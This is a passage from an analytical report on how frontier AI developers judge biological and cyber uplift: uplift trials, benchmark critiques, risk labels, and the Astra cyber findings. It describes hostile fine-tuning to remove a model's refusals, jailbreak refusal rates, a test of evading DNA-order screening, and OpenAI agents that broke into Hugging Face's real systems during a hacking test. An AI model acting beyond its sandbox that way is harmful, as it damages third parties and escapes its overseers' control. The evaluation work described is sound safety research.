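| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
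| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| A coding task about DNA fragments | 16.7% | 77.8% | None reported |
| Long-form virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | None reported |

AI helped on all eight sets except the long-form virology task. The researchers had given every participant the key scientific paper for that task, which probably removed the part of the work where AI would have been most useful. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions.

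These results are strong evidence that AI helped novices answer difficult questions, but they come from a small number of people. Ten participants without a scientific background answered the short questions over two months, alternating between working with and without AI. Another 47 people, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, did the longer tasks, usually one each. Some participants had evaluated language models before, so they may have been better at using them than ordinary novices.

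Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with AI showed no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards. This is weak evidence about ASL-3, because only 11% of participants used Opus 4 and the tests did not involve requesting help with a weapon.

### Why the laboratory results were lower

Both studies took place in 2025 and used several of the same models. The most common explanation for the gap between their results is tacit knowledge, or know-how that is hard to put into words, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Participants in both groups of the Active Site trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because a video can show a technique instead of describing it. But the trial only partly supports this explanation. Its planners had expected cell culture to be difficult because it depends on tacit knowledge, yet more than half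 of the participants with only the internet succeeded at it.

#### Getting useful answers from a model

Novices also did not use the models as well as they could have. In the Scale AI and SecureBio study, models working alone scored 49.2% on a molecular biology test, while novices using models scored 25.3%. On LAB-Bench the figures were 60.5% and 42.2%. Some participants evidently rejected good answers or asked poor questions. But on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, novices with AI beat even the best model.

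In a laboratory, a novice must also notice what has gone wrong and describe it. In a test like SecureBio's, experts have already done much of this by writing the questions in precise technical language. In Active Site's study, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model diagnose a failed experiment. Heavier users of the models did no better at cell culture, so more use alone would probably not have helped. Over the eight weeks, the AI group came to see the models as less helpful, while people without AI became more convinced that a model would have helped them.

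Misplaced trust may also do more damage in a laboratory than on a test. When Zhang and colleagues' participants were completely confident in an answer they had reached with AI, they scored about 45% on average. A wrong answer in a laboratory can ruin days of work, and a beginner may not be able to tell whether the instructions or their own technique caused the failure.

#### Wrong advice

The models also made mistakes. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) is a joint analysis by SecureBio and RAND of the Active Site participants' chats and notebooks. It focuses on the DNA assembly task, the only one where the AI group had a lower success rate than the internet group.

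The original analysis recorded 56 of the 77 people in the AI group as requesting the correct materials, but many of them had requested several options and then used the wrong ones. When the analysts checked what people used in their last attempt, they found only 29 whose approach could have worked. Twelve people succeeded, which is 41% of the 29 but only 21% of the 56. The lower rate had suggested that most of the 56 failed because they lacked practical skill.

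Choosing the materials was a computing problem, and the models often got it wrong. If all 60 people who requested materials had used a workable approach and succeeded at the same rate as those who did, about 25 would have finished the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench. Still, the analysis shows that the lack of a large uplift is partly due to faults in the models, which developers can fix, so it is not a pure measure of how far the need for manual skill protects against misuse.

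#### The choice of tasks

A test scores each answer separately, while a project succeeds only if many decisions are all right. For example, a hypothetical person who makes the right decision 80% of the time would score 80% on a test but complete a project of ten independent decisions only 11% of the time. Repeated attempts improve those odds, but each one takes time, and the Active Site participants had eight weeks.

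In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 tasks based on raw experimental data. OpenAI noted that existing tests use charts and images selected for scientific papers and may miss the ambiguity of daily lab work, such as unclear images and conflicting observations. The new test addresses part of this problem, but it measures how AI agents perform, not how people perform when using them.

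### Epoch AI's criticism of the companies' tests

Ho and Berg had warned in June 2025 that written tests might be a poor guide to practical danger. They examined the biological evaluations of eight AI companies and found that automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Companies described many of the other evaluations so briefly that outsiders could not tell what they measured. Even the clearly described tests could be artificial. ProtocolQA, for example, uses errors that its makers inserted into published procedures, but an attacker could look up the correct versions.

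Their main objection was that the evaluations barely tested the two obstacles sceptics consider most important, physical skill and access to a well-equipped laboratory. They thought laboratory trials were probably necessary to answer the sceptics, but that even these could mislead. A trial might overestimate the danger by providing a laboratory that an attacker would have to find, or underestimate it by giving people too little time and motivation. The Active Site trial had both features, so it is unclear whether it overestimated or underestimated the danger overall.

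In *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*, SecureBio replies to critics who want laboratory trials in place of tests. It accepts that trials of people doing biological tasks would be the strongest evidence, but argues that tests also belong in a hierarchy of evidence that starts with theoretical arguments. SecureBio writes many of these tests, so it has an interest in their value.

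Tests are useful in practice because trials are slow. According to METR, the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and four frontier models came out while it was running. A company may have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. The METR article proposes running large trials about twice a year and using their results to check the quicker tests. This would work only if companies could tighten safeguards after release, which they cannot do once they have published a model's weights.

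Tests can still show that models are changing. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many test tasks no longer provide useful information, but that recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that might be relevant to real risks. The link to real risk is theoretical. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) also examines how far the measurements are from an estimate of that risk. The Active Site result suggests that Ho and Berg were right to be cautious, because people who knew the test scores expected a larger effect than the trial found.

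### RAND's argument about tacit knowledge

In the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments give a false sense of security because they assume that weapons development requires skills nobody can put into words. They point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb, and to written accounts of how to produce viruses. From these cases they identify elements of technical success that a language model can explain.

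They then asked three models from 2024, Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about producing a live virus from synthetic DNA. They judged the answers accurate and concluded that models could already guide motivated users towards biological weapons.

One objection is that nobody in the study tried to follow the guidance. The Active Site participants did follow advice from newer models, and about 95% of them failed to complete the core sequence. The models also gave wrong advice often enough to matter, at least to people who couldn't recognise it. One bomb-maker's success shows that a determined amateur can learn a difficult technique, but it doesn't show how many who try will succeed. Making an explosive also takes different skills from growing and handling a virus.

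*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) defends a more limited version of RAND's argument. Drawing on the experience of its authors and other SecureBio scientists, it divides tacit knowledge by how long it takes to learn. Basic manual techniques take days with supervision or weeks without it. Performing a whole procedure reliably takes weeks to months, and diagnosing a failure that no document describes takes years. The paper argues that the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills, which thousands of high-school students learn each year for an international biology competition.

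Active Site's cell culture results support the part of the argument about basic skills. Its results for the core sequence are less favourable, because people who have learned each technique may still fail at a project that needs several of them. The students in a competition also have teachers and a laboratory, which a lone attacker would probably lack. The disagreement depends mainly on whether the simplest dangerous route requires only basic skills, and a trial with harmless materials can test that only indirectly.

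Active Site's participants also had much less time than a serious attacker might have. Anthropic's CBRN-3 threshold allows up to a year, and Jia and colleagues' estimates suggest that someone could learn a good deal more in that time. But the internet group would improve with practice too, so a longer trial would show a larger uplift only if AI made people learn faster or helped them past problems that time alone would not solve.

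### Evidence about 2026 models

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models. The Active Site trial, the largest laboratory study, ended on 22 August 2025, so it provides direct evidence only about models that are now more than a year old. Its participants had access to GPT-5 for only about two weeks.

There is reason to expect a larger effect from newer models. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that had misled Active Site's participants, and that they handle badly written prompts, which are common among novices, much better than the 2025 models did. These findings concern the models' answers and do not show that people would now succeed more often in the lab, but they do mean that one explanation for the weak 2025 result no longer applies to newer models.

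More recent trials have used written work, with mixed results. Amazon found no "material" uplift in biology among non-experts. Anthropic's trials of later models studied people with biology PhDs. In a 2026 trial of Claude Mythos Preview, these experts scored 0.64 with the model and 0.37 with the internet alone, but graders considered none of the plans fully workable. Because the participants were already skilled, this uplift of about 1.7 times doesn't show how much novices would gain.

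Some of the 2025 findings will last longer than others:

- The estimate of 1.42 times, and the limit of 2.62, apply to the models of mid-2025 and to people with about four hours of training in using them.
- The accuracy figures from the Scale AI and SecureBio study also belong to that generation. They may understate what novices can do with newer models.
- The success rates of people without AI should remain useful. METR notes that experts had disagreed about how well novices would do on their own, and the trial gave them a baseline for later studies.
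- The gap between tests and laboratory work is probably general, but its size will change as models give better advice and people learn to use them.

### What the studies mean for the two labels

The Active Site trial is the most relevant to Anthropic's label. Participants could use Claude Opus 4 from the first day, with the classifiers off, and the control group had the internet without AI, which is close to the baseline Anthropic used in its own trial. The result suggests uplift in practical work was lower than the 2.53-fold uplift Anthropic measured for written plans, as the company had expected. The trial doesn't isolate the effect of Opus 4, because participants could switch between models from three companies.

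Even if Anthropic had had these results in May 2025, it might not have been able to rule out CBRN-3. With the headroom assumed in the earlier example, ruling it out would require an upper limit below about 2.3. The pooled model's upper limits were 2.35 for the core sequence and 2.62 for a typical task. The trial also left out obtaining materials and using a weapon, both of which Anthropic's threshold includes. A novice could fail at these stages, but a model might also help with them.

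The evidence about OpenAI's label is less direct because ChatGPT Agent is not on the list of models in the trial. The list does include o3, which OpenAI considered close to the High threshold and only slightly less capable than the agent. If o3 and its competitors gave novices modest practical help, a slightly better model probably did not give them much more. But the agent's clearest advantage was in finding and combining scientific literature, which the Active Site trial did not measure separately. OpenAI also never defined "meaningful" assistance in numbers. A 1.4-fold increase in success might or might not qualify, so the trial can weaken the case for the label but not refute it.

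A null result does not by itself make a precautionary decision wrong, because the decision depended on the probability of danger, not on a claim that the danger was real. The result should lower that probability by an amount that depends on the trial's statistical power. Suppose a model had a 10% chance of being dangerous before the trial, and a dangerous model would double the odds of completing the core sequence. The trial had only a 36% chance of detecting such an effect, and so a 64% chance of missing it. If AI had no effect, the trial would have reported no significant difference at least 95% of the time. The non-significant result therefore lowers the probability only from 10% to about 7%. If a dangerous model would triple the odds, the probability falls to about 3%.

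The actual counts slightly favoured the internet group, which is stronger evidence against a large effect than a non-significant result alone. Using those counts lowers the probability that the model is dangerous to roughly 4.5% if a dangerous model would double the odds, and to roughly 2% if it would triple them, although the better results on individual tasks would raise both figures again. In the earlier example, protections were justified above a probability of 2%, so a developer in that position would keep them in the first case and be close to indifferent in the second.

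Both companies also had to decide before any of these results existed. The specialists and forecasters who predicted the trial's outcome expected AI to more than double the completion rate, so the companies' concern was in line with informed opinion. METR adds that acting early is practical because safeguards take months to build and they improve with use. A company that waited for a trial to demonstrate uplift could already have a dangerous model on the market and no tested protections. This argument is strongest when the protections are cheap and do little to obstruct legitimate research. It would be much weaker if a larger trial, with tasks that left participants room to improve, ruled out even a small uplift and the company kept expensive restrictions anyway.

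## Did later models and other developers receive the same label for the same reason?

In biology, OpenAI and Anthropic kept giving their leading models the high-risk labels they had first applied in 2025, increasingly because an earlier model already had the label. Google reported a milder warning. In cybersecurity, by contrast, OpenAI moved in 2026 from precautionary labels to a finding that one of its models had the dangerous ability.

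CB-1 is Anthropic's 2026 threshold for help to people with basic technical training. It resembles CBRN-3 but covers only chemical and biological weapons. CB-2 concerns the development of new chemical and biological weapons. Google's alert threshold is an early warning set below what it calls a critical capability level. OpenAI's Critical level is the one above High. In the table, "inherited" means the developer pointed to its treatment of earlier models.

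| Date | Model | Domain | Decision | Stated ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | CBRN | ASL-3 protections | Not ruled out |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT Agent | Biology and chemistry | High | Precaution; no definitive evidence |
| Aug 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | CBRN | Alert threshold possibly reached | Early warning |
| Aug 2025 | gpt-oss | Biology; cybersecurity | Below High | Weaker than o3 even after hostile fine-tuning |
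| Aug 2025 | GPT-5, reasoning version | Biology and chemistry | High | Precaution; inherited |
| Sept 2025 | GPT-5-Codex | Biology and chemistry | High | Inherited |
| Nov 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Cybersecurity | Below High | Short of the threshold, but crossing expected soon |
| Dec 2025 | GPT-5.2-Codex | Cybersecurity | Below High | Not consistent enough |
| Early 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Cybersecurity | Alert threshold reached | Test results; critical level not reached |
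| Feb 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Cybersecurity | High | Not ruled out |
| Feb 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Biology and chemistry | High | Inherited |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Biology and chemistry | CB-1, not CB-2 | CB-1 uncertain; CB-2 a close judgement |
| 7 Aug 2026 | Astra, before release | Cybersecurity | Possibly Critical | Not ruled out |
| 1 Sept 2026 | Astra | Cybersecurity | Critical | Demonstrated |
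| 1 Sept 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | Biology and chemistry | CB-1, not CB-2 | CB-1 inherited |
| 22 Sept 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Biology and chemistry | CB-1, not CB-2 | Little different from Mythos 5.1 |
| Nov 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 | Biology and chemistry | Not CB-2 | Modest gains; persistent errors of judgement |

### How the biological label passed from model to model

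OpenAI released GPT-5 three weeks after ChatGPT Agent and justified the High label with the agent's precedent and the same lack of definitive evidence. A month later it applied the label to a coding model, and the *GPT-5-Codex System Card* gives only GPT-5's treatment as the reason. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) likewise gives only the company's treatment of other models in the GPT-5 series. In August 2026 OpenAI also treated new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna as High.

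Once a developer has labelled a model high-risk because nobody could rule out the danger, it can hardly avoid giving a somewhat better successor the same label. It could drop the label only with new evidence that the stronger model is safe. The later labels therefore depend on the first, so if OpenAI was too cautious about ChatGPT Agent, it was probably too cautious about several of the models that followed.

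The biological tests of GPT-5.3-Codex were largely inconclusive. It performed much like GPT-5.2-Codex on questions about tacit knowledge. On ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find errors in laboratory procedures, it was still below the median expert's 42%, as ChatGPT Agent had been seven months earlier. OpenAI had added a harder test, TroubleshootingBench, based on 52 procedures that scientists had used themselves. The scientists substantially altered any that came from publications. Each procedure has three questions about a realistic mistake. OpenAI set its indicative threshold at 36.4%, the 80th-percentile score among 12 experts. GPT-5.3-Codex again scored about the same as its predecessors.

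OpenAI also counts a refusal as a correct answer when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. On the tacit-knowledge test, one version of GPT-5.2 refused or gave a deliberately limited answer 30% of the time. The rule keeps refusals from hiding a dangerous ability, but it also makes it harder to show that a harmless model is below the threshold.

#### Anthropic's wording

Similarly, by June 2026 Anthropic had deployed its ASL-3 classifiers for chemical and biological misuse with "all recent frontier models", as it wrote when it released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic, 2026). The two are forms of the same model, but Fable has extra safeguards and is open to everyone, while Mythos goes to vetted partners.

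Anthropic gave a slightly stronger reason for Mythos 5 than for Opus 4. It said it was "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes CB-1, but its assessments were consistent with Mythos 5 giving specific, usable information that would save even experts a lot of time. *CB Threat Models*, an outside summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model from April 2026, reports much the same evidence and calls the threshold "likely crossed". This is evidence that the models can help, rather than just a failure to rule that out, but it concerns help to experts, while CB-1 is about people with only basic training.

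The summary of Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 states that the model "has CB-1 capabilities", which is firmer than Anthropic's earlier wording, but the detailed section concludes only that those capabilities "may cross" the threshold. That section also repeats that certainty is difficult and notes that Anthropic has "conservatively treated" earlier models as CB-1. Three weeks later, Anthropic again used the word "treat" for Claude Opus 5.5. The firmer wording was therefore probably a loose summary and not a new finding.

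Mythos 5.1's biology scores are high but hard to interpret. It scored 81% and 87% on the two long virology tasks. In 2025 Anthropic treated any score over 80% on these tasks as showing that a model had the capability. It now calls 80% a "benchmark of notable capability", which is a weaker claim. Opus 4's best of five attempts had already reached 83% on the first task, so that task can't show much about progress since then. On the Virology Capabilities Test, Mythos 5.1 scored 58%, compared with 22.1% for the experts. In the test of evading DNA-order screening, it met every criterion for only one of ten targets. Anthropic plans to drop that test because it doubts that a good score means a design would work.

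The description varied among Claude models. Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model, would give only limited uplift to people who could not otherwise develop such weapons, though it was uncertain about part of that judgement.

### Google and the developers without a comparable label

Google published its first biological warning on 1 August 2025, two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent. The Decoder's *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks* reports that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think may have reached the alert threshold for "Uplift Level 1", which concerns significant help to attackers with few resources. The article overstates this by describing it as crossing "a critical threshold", since Google sets its alerts below the critical level to get early warning.

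The alert threshold lets Google report that a model is close to the critical level without treating it as dangerous. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists the framework's four domains as CBRN, cybersecurity, machine-learning research and harmful manipulation. Gemini 3 Pro reached the alert threshold in cybersecurity, so Google ran additional tests on its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro. According to the result reproduced by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' policies and documents, the newer model was more capable and also reached the alert threshold, but fell short of the critical level. An alert followed by a negative finding is more informative than "we could not rule it out", because it puts both a lower and an upper limit on the model's capability.

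The International AI Safety Report 2026 attributes the 2025 precautions to developers' inability to rule out that their models could meaningfully help novices. This explanation fits Anthropic and OpenAI better than Google, because a model can set off Google's alert while still being clearly below the dangerous level.

xAI, the maker of Grok, reported evidence of a different kind. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) gives the model's "abuse potential", including how often it complied with harmful tasks in a test called AgentHarm (8% and 10%). It also describes instructions to refuse requests about developing CBRN or cyber weapons. These figures measure what the model is willing to do with its safeguards on. A model that refuses nine harmful requests in ten could be either harmless or very capable underneath, so its refusal rate can't stand in for a capability finding.

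Outsiders can learn even less from a developer that has no thresholds. METR's December 2025 count of safety frameworks included twelve companies, none of them Chinese. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) also found no uplift trials at Meta or at two leading Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI. A company with no thresholds would leave both dangerous and harmless models unlabelled, so the missing label should not change an estimate of a model's capability.

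### How OpenAI ruled out High capability for gpt-oss

Two days before it labelled GPT-5 as High, OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. Users can retrain such a model to stop refusing, and they can run it without the classifiers and account bans that protect a hosted product. OpenAI therefore had to consider what gpt-oss could do after someone had deliberately made it more dangerous.

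In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss as dangerous as they could, using a method they called malicious fine-tuning. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating threats and trained the model on them by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, while it could browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it to write and run code to solve capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking puzzles where the goal is to find a hidden piece of text. They then compared the retrained models with other open-weight models and with closed ones.

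*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* reports that the retrained gpt-oss did worse than o3, which OpenAI had placed below High in both domains. The retrained model may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models, but it did not substantially advance what was already available. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss stayed below High, and this result contributed to its decision to publish the weights.

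METR (2025), an outside reviewer, examined how OpenAI had tested whether malicious fine-tuning could raise gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two versions, to High capability. METR did not assess the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should release it, so its review supports the design of the experiment more than the decision to release the model.

#### Why this was possible for one model and not the other

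OpenAI had two advantages in assessing gpt-oss. The model was less capable than the company's best, so a direct comparison with a model already below the threshold could show whether gpt-oss crossed it, without an uplift trial. The researchers had also tested the effect of hostile retraining, which removed part of the uncertainty about how far others could push the model. Much of the safety margin in Anthropic's policy exists to cover that uncertainty.

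However, the comparison depends on the rating of o3 being correct. OpenAI considered o3 very close to High in biology, and nineteen days earlier it had given the High label to an agent it found about as capable as o3. If o3 was above the threshold, the study would show only that gpt-oss was less dangerous than another dangerous model. OpenAI's researchers were also limited to the methods and data available in mid-2025, but people who downloaded gpt-oss can keep retraining it for years because nobody can recall the weights.

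The earlier decision rule also gives a different threshold for open-weight models. A developer can add classifiers to a hosted model with little loss of value, but the only dependable protection for an open model is to withhold it, which gives up the whole value of the release. Suppose withholding loses 20 units of value instead of 1 and prevents all the harm, and the potential harm is still 100. The probability that justifies protection then rises from 2% to 20%, or to 4% if the harm is five times as great because the release is irreversible. A developer could reasonably label a hosted model because of a 3% chance of danger but not withhold an open one for the same reason. This makes the decision to rule out gpt-oss hard to compare with the decision to label GPT-5, even though the same company made both in the same week.

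The study also offers indirect evidence about developers that publish no labels. If gpt-oss was only slightly better in biology than other open-weight models, then some of those models were already not far behind gpt-oss, and so perhaps not far behind o3.

### From precaution to evidence in cybersecurity

OpenAI defines High capability in cybersecurity as the ability to remove existing bottlenecks to scaling up attacks. A model could do this by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice. In November 2025 OpenAI placed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below that level but expected models to cross it soon. OpenAI called its successor "very capable" but also placed it below High. GPT-5.3-Codex, released on 5 February 2026, was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity.

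The company had studied past cyberattacks that caused severe harm and found that each required three skills. It matched each skill with a test and set "canary" thresholds, which are scores that serve as warnings.

| Test | Skill | GPT-5.3-Codex | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional capture-the-flag | Finding and using flaws | Same as GPT-5.2-Codex | Tests isolated skills on scripted problems |
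| CVE-Bench | Consistency | 90%, against 87% for GPT-5.2-Codex | Covers only web applications |
| Cyber Range | Carrying out an attack from start to finish | Passed, with some scenarios unsolved | No active defenders; tidier than a real network |

Earlier models had missed at least one threshold. GPT-5.2-Codex, for example, was not consistent enough. GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three, and OpenAI concluded that it could no longer rule out High capability. OpenAI stated that passing is necessary but not sufficient for High capability, since a model might do well on all three tests and still fail against a well-defended target.

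OpenAI made the same kind of inference here as in the biological cases, but documented it much better. It never published the scores that would have kept ChatGPT Agent below High. Here an outsider can see which tests mattered and why the result changed. The change may have been small, since the two models were level on the hacking puzzles and the three-point gap on CVE-Bench is about three of the 102 attempts OpenAI ran (34 challenges, three times each). Any large improvement must have come on the Cyber Range.

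As in 2025, the public statements were less careful than the documents. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the model "hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026). In its announcement, the company said it had no definitive evidence that the model could fully automate cyberattacks.

#### The evidence that followed

Direct evidence of offensive ability appeared within months, some of it by accident. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Breaking into a real company's systems is much better evidence than a score on puzzles, although it shows little about how the same agents would do against harder targets.

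On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model that had not taken part in that incident. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general goal. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes a decision made the night before, after a few days of testing. The company paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and increased its monitoring.

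By 1 September, 25 days later, it had dropped the qualification. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) states that the model meets the Critical threshold and gives the reasons:

- Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks.
- Because Astra might have seen those answers in training, OpenAI built a new set from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, a browser component. Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol and, along the way, found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.
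- In assessments led by experts, it found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and combined them into working attacks. One of these let a web page run commands on the computer that opened it.

These results show that the model could find unknown flaws and build working attacks, which is the central ability in the definition. The remaining uncertainty is about how many critical systems it could attack. OpenAI named only one browser and one operating system, so concluding that it could attack "many" still requires judgement. OpenAI released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra, and the company's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it OpenAI's first model to reach Critical. OpenAI initially limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers, so ordinary customers did not get all of the model's ability. Astra also refused 91.5% of requests in the company's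 jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

#### How good an early signal was the precaution?

The warning was useful for Astra. OpenAI first expressed doubt about whether one model was dangerous, then strengthened its protections and confirmed the danger less than a month later.

The February label is harder to judge. A stronger model's success in August and September does not show that GPT-5.3-Codex had crossed the High threshold. The label did correctly anticipate where the series was heading, but if models improve every few months, almost any such warning will eventually be followed by a model that justifies it. Astra is the only clear case so far in which someone later established whether the warning was right, and one confirmed warning is not enough to conclude that most precautionary labels turn out to be right.

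### Why biology may not follow the same course

OpenAI compared its response to Astra with its preparations for High biological capability in June 2025. The precautions were similar, but the ways of resolving the doubt are very different.

In cybersecurity, researchers can test a model directly by having it attack an isolated computer. A machine can check in seconds whether the attack gained control, and researchers can repeat the attempt hundreds of times and report the flaws they find so that others can fix them. In biology, nobody can responsibly test whether a model helps someone make a working weapon. Researchers use written plans or harmless materials instead, which leaves some doubt about whether the model would help with a real weapon.

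OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity describes what a model can do by itself, so testers need only the model. The biological thresholds describe what a novice can do with a model's help, so the results also depend on the novice's skill, patience and judgement. After a few days of testing, OpenAI suspected that Astra had reached the Critical level, and it took a few weeks to confirm this, while the Active Site trial took more than a year.

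Real-world misuse provides some evidence about both cyber and biological capability, but the cyber evidence is more informative. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyber operations and biological misuse. Investigators can often see whether an attacker who used a model to break into a network succeeded. If a user is banned after asking about pathogens, investigators learn about the user's intent and about the safeguards, but not whether the user could have succeeded.

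A biological label could remain unresolved for years whether or not it was correct. There has been no finding like Astra's in biology since the first labels of 2025, but this is weak evidence that the models lack the capability, because developers had no comparably quick way to demonstrate it.

### The uncertainty at the next threshold

As of early December 2026, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have withdrawn a biological label, and they have little reason to try. Anthropic writes that it may spend less time determining whether a model has crossed a threshold when the relevant protections are already in place. This is a sensible use of staff, but it could make the question a lower priority for the company best able to settle it.

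Attention has moved to CB-2, the threshold a model crosses if it can stand in for the experts whose scarcity is now the main barrier to developing new biological and chemical weapons. In June 2026 Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 did not cross it, but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. It thought the model could probably speed up a well-resourced team of experts and materially improve the team's chances of success.

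Anthropic then added protections without adding the label. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because skilled attackers can disguise dangerous work as ordinary research. Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 got the same CB-2 verdict, and Anthropic kept the expanded safeguards for both generally available models, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5. The company had applied the label and the extra protections together in 2025, but a count of labels in 2026 would miss its most restrictive biological precaution.

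The absence of a CB-2 label is also less reassuring than ruling out a threshold was in 2025, when serious doubt was enough to trigger ASL-3. *Section 2*, from the same outside summary of the Mythos Preview card, reports that Anthropic's newer policy focuses less on ruling thresholds in or out and more on overall risk. "Does not cross CB-2" is now a best judgement that Anthropic can make while still having considerable doubt.

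#### What the evidence on CB-2 looks like

Biology experts gave Mythos 5.1 a median score of 2 out of 4 for uplift, meaning that it saved them meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. No expert gave it a 4, the level of a world-leading specialist. Anthropic also ran an exercise on protecting crops from an engineered disease, in which five biologists with PhDs each worked with an expert in language models. The teams with plant-disease experts did slightly better overall, but graders could not reliably tell their work from that of the generalists, and the best generalist team outscored one plant-disease team on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

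That result suggests that the model can replace some expertise. But Anthropic also noted that the model lacked original ideas, made overly optimistic plans, invented estimates and misread published research. People who knew the subject caught such errors more often than people who didn't, which limits how far the model can replace expertise.

Mythos 5.2, released in November, improved on this modestly. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from another set of exercises. Graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the submissions without the model, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5, but no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews most major system cards, agreed that the model had not reached CB-2. But he asked what higher number would have changed the decision, and doubted that this method would catch a sudden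 improvement in advance.

His question identifies the main weakness of the CB-2 decisions. Anthropic hasn't committed to treating any particular result as decisive, so outsiders can't tell how close each model came to the threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists an update to the threshold.

### What a label can show once every leading model has one

A label that every model receives can't help anyone tell models apart. In the earlier example, learning that a model had the label raised the probability that it had a dangerous capability from 10% to 21%. If developers labelled every model, that probability would stay at 10%.

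Information theory gives the same result in a more general form. If a share q of models has a label, learning whether a particular model has it provides on average at most

H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

bits of information about anything else, including the model's real capability. The maximum is one bit, when half the models have the label. At 95% it is 0.29 bits, and at 100% it is zero. Leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic are now at or near the top of that range for the first biological threshold.

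The exceptions are then more informative than the rule, because they distinguish one model from others of its time. The findings that gpt-oss was below High and that Sonnet 5 offered limited uplift are two examples. A decision to remove the label from a model that had inherited it would be another, particularly if a laboratory trial supported the decision.

OpenAI rated its models below High in cybersecurity in December 2025, High in February 2026 and Critical that September. The Critical rating rests on direct evidence, so the sequence shows a real increase in the models' ability to attack computer systems. The pace of that increase is less certain because the tests changed somewhat between the early and late decisions. OpenAI rebuilt its set of hacking puzzles in July 2025 and expanded the Cyber Range for three later releases. OpenAI has no level above Critical, so further growth in cyber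 capability will not produce a new label.

The biology labels have not changed in this way. OpenAI's label was High in July 2025 and still High in August 2026, and Anthropic's models have stayed between the first threshold and the second. This is compatible with slow progress, but also with rapid progress within a single wide band. Repeating one uplift trial with successive models, using the same tasks and the same kind of participants, would be a better way to measure any trend in biological capability.

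## Could company interests or changed rules explain a designation?

Publicity is a poor explanation for the 2025 biology labels, because both companies paid for protections when they could have issued a warning for free. Commercial interests probably matter more at the higher thresholds, where a label could stop a product. Both companies have rewritten their rules since 2023, so labels from different years do not always mean the same thing.

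### The charge that warnings serve the company

David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, made a prominent version of this charge in October 2025. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) quotes him as accusing the company of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy". Regulatory capture means shaping regulation to benefit a company, for example by backing rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Sacks also blamed Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging startups.

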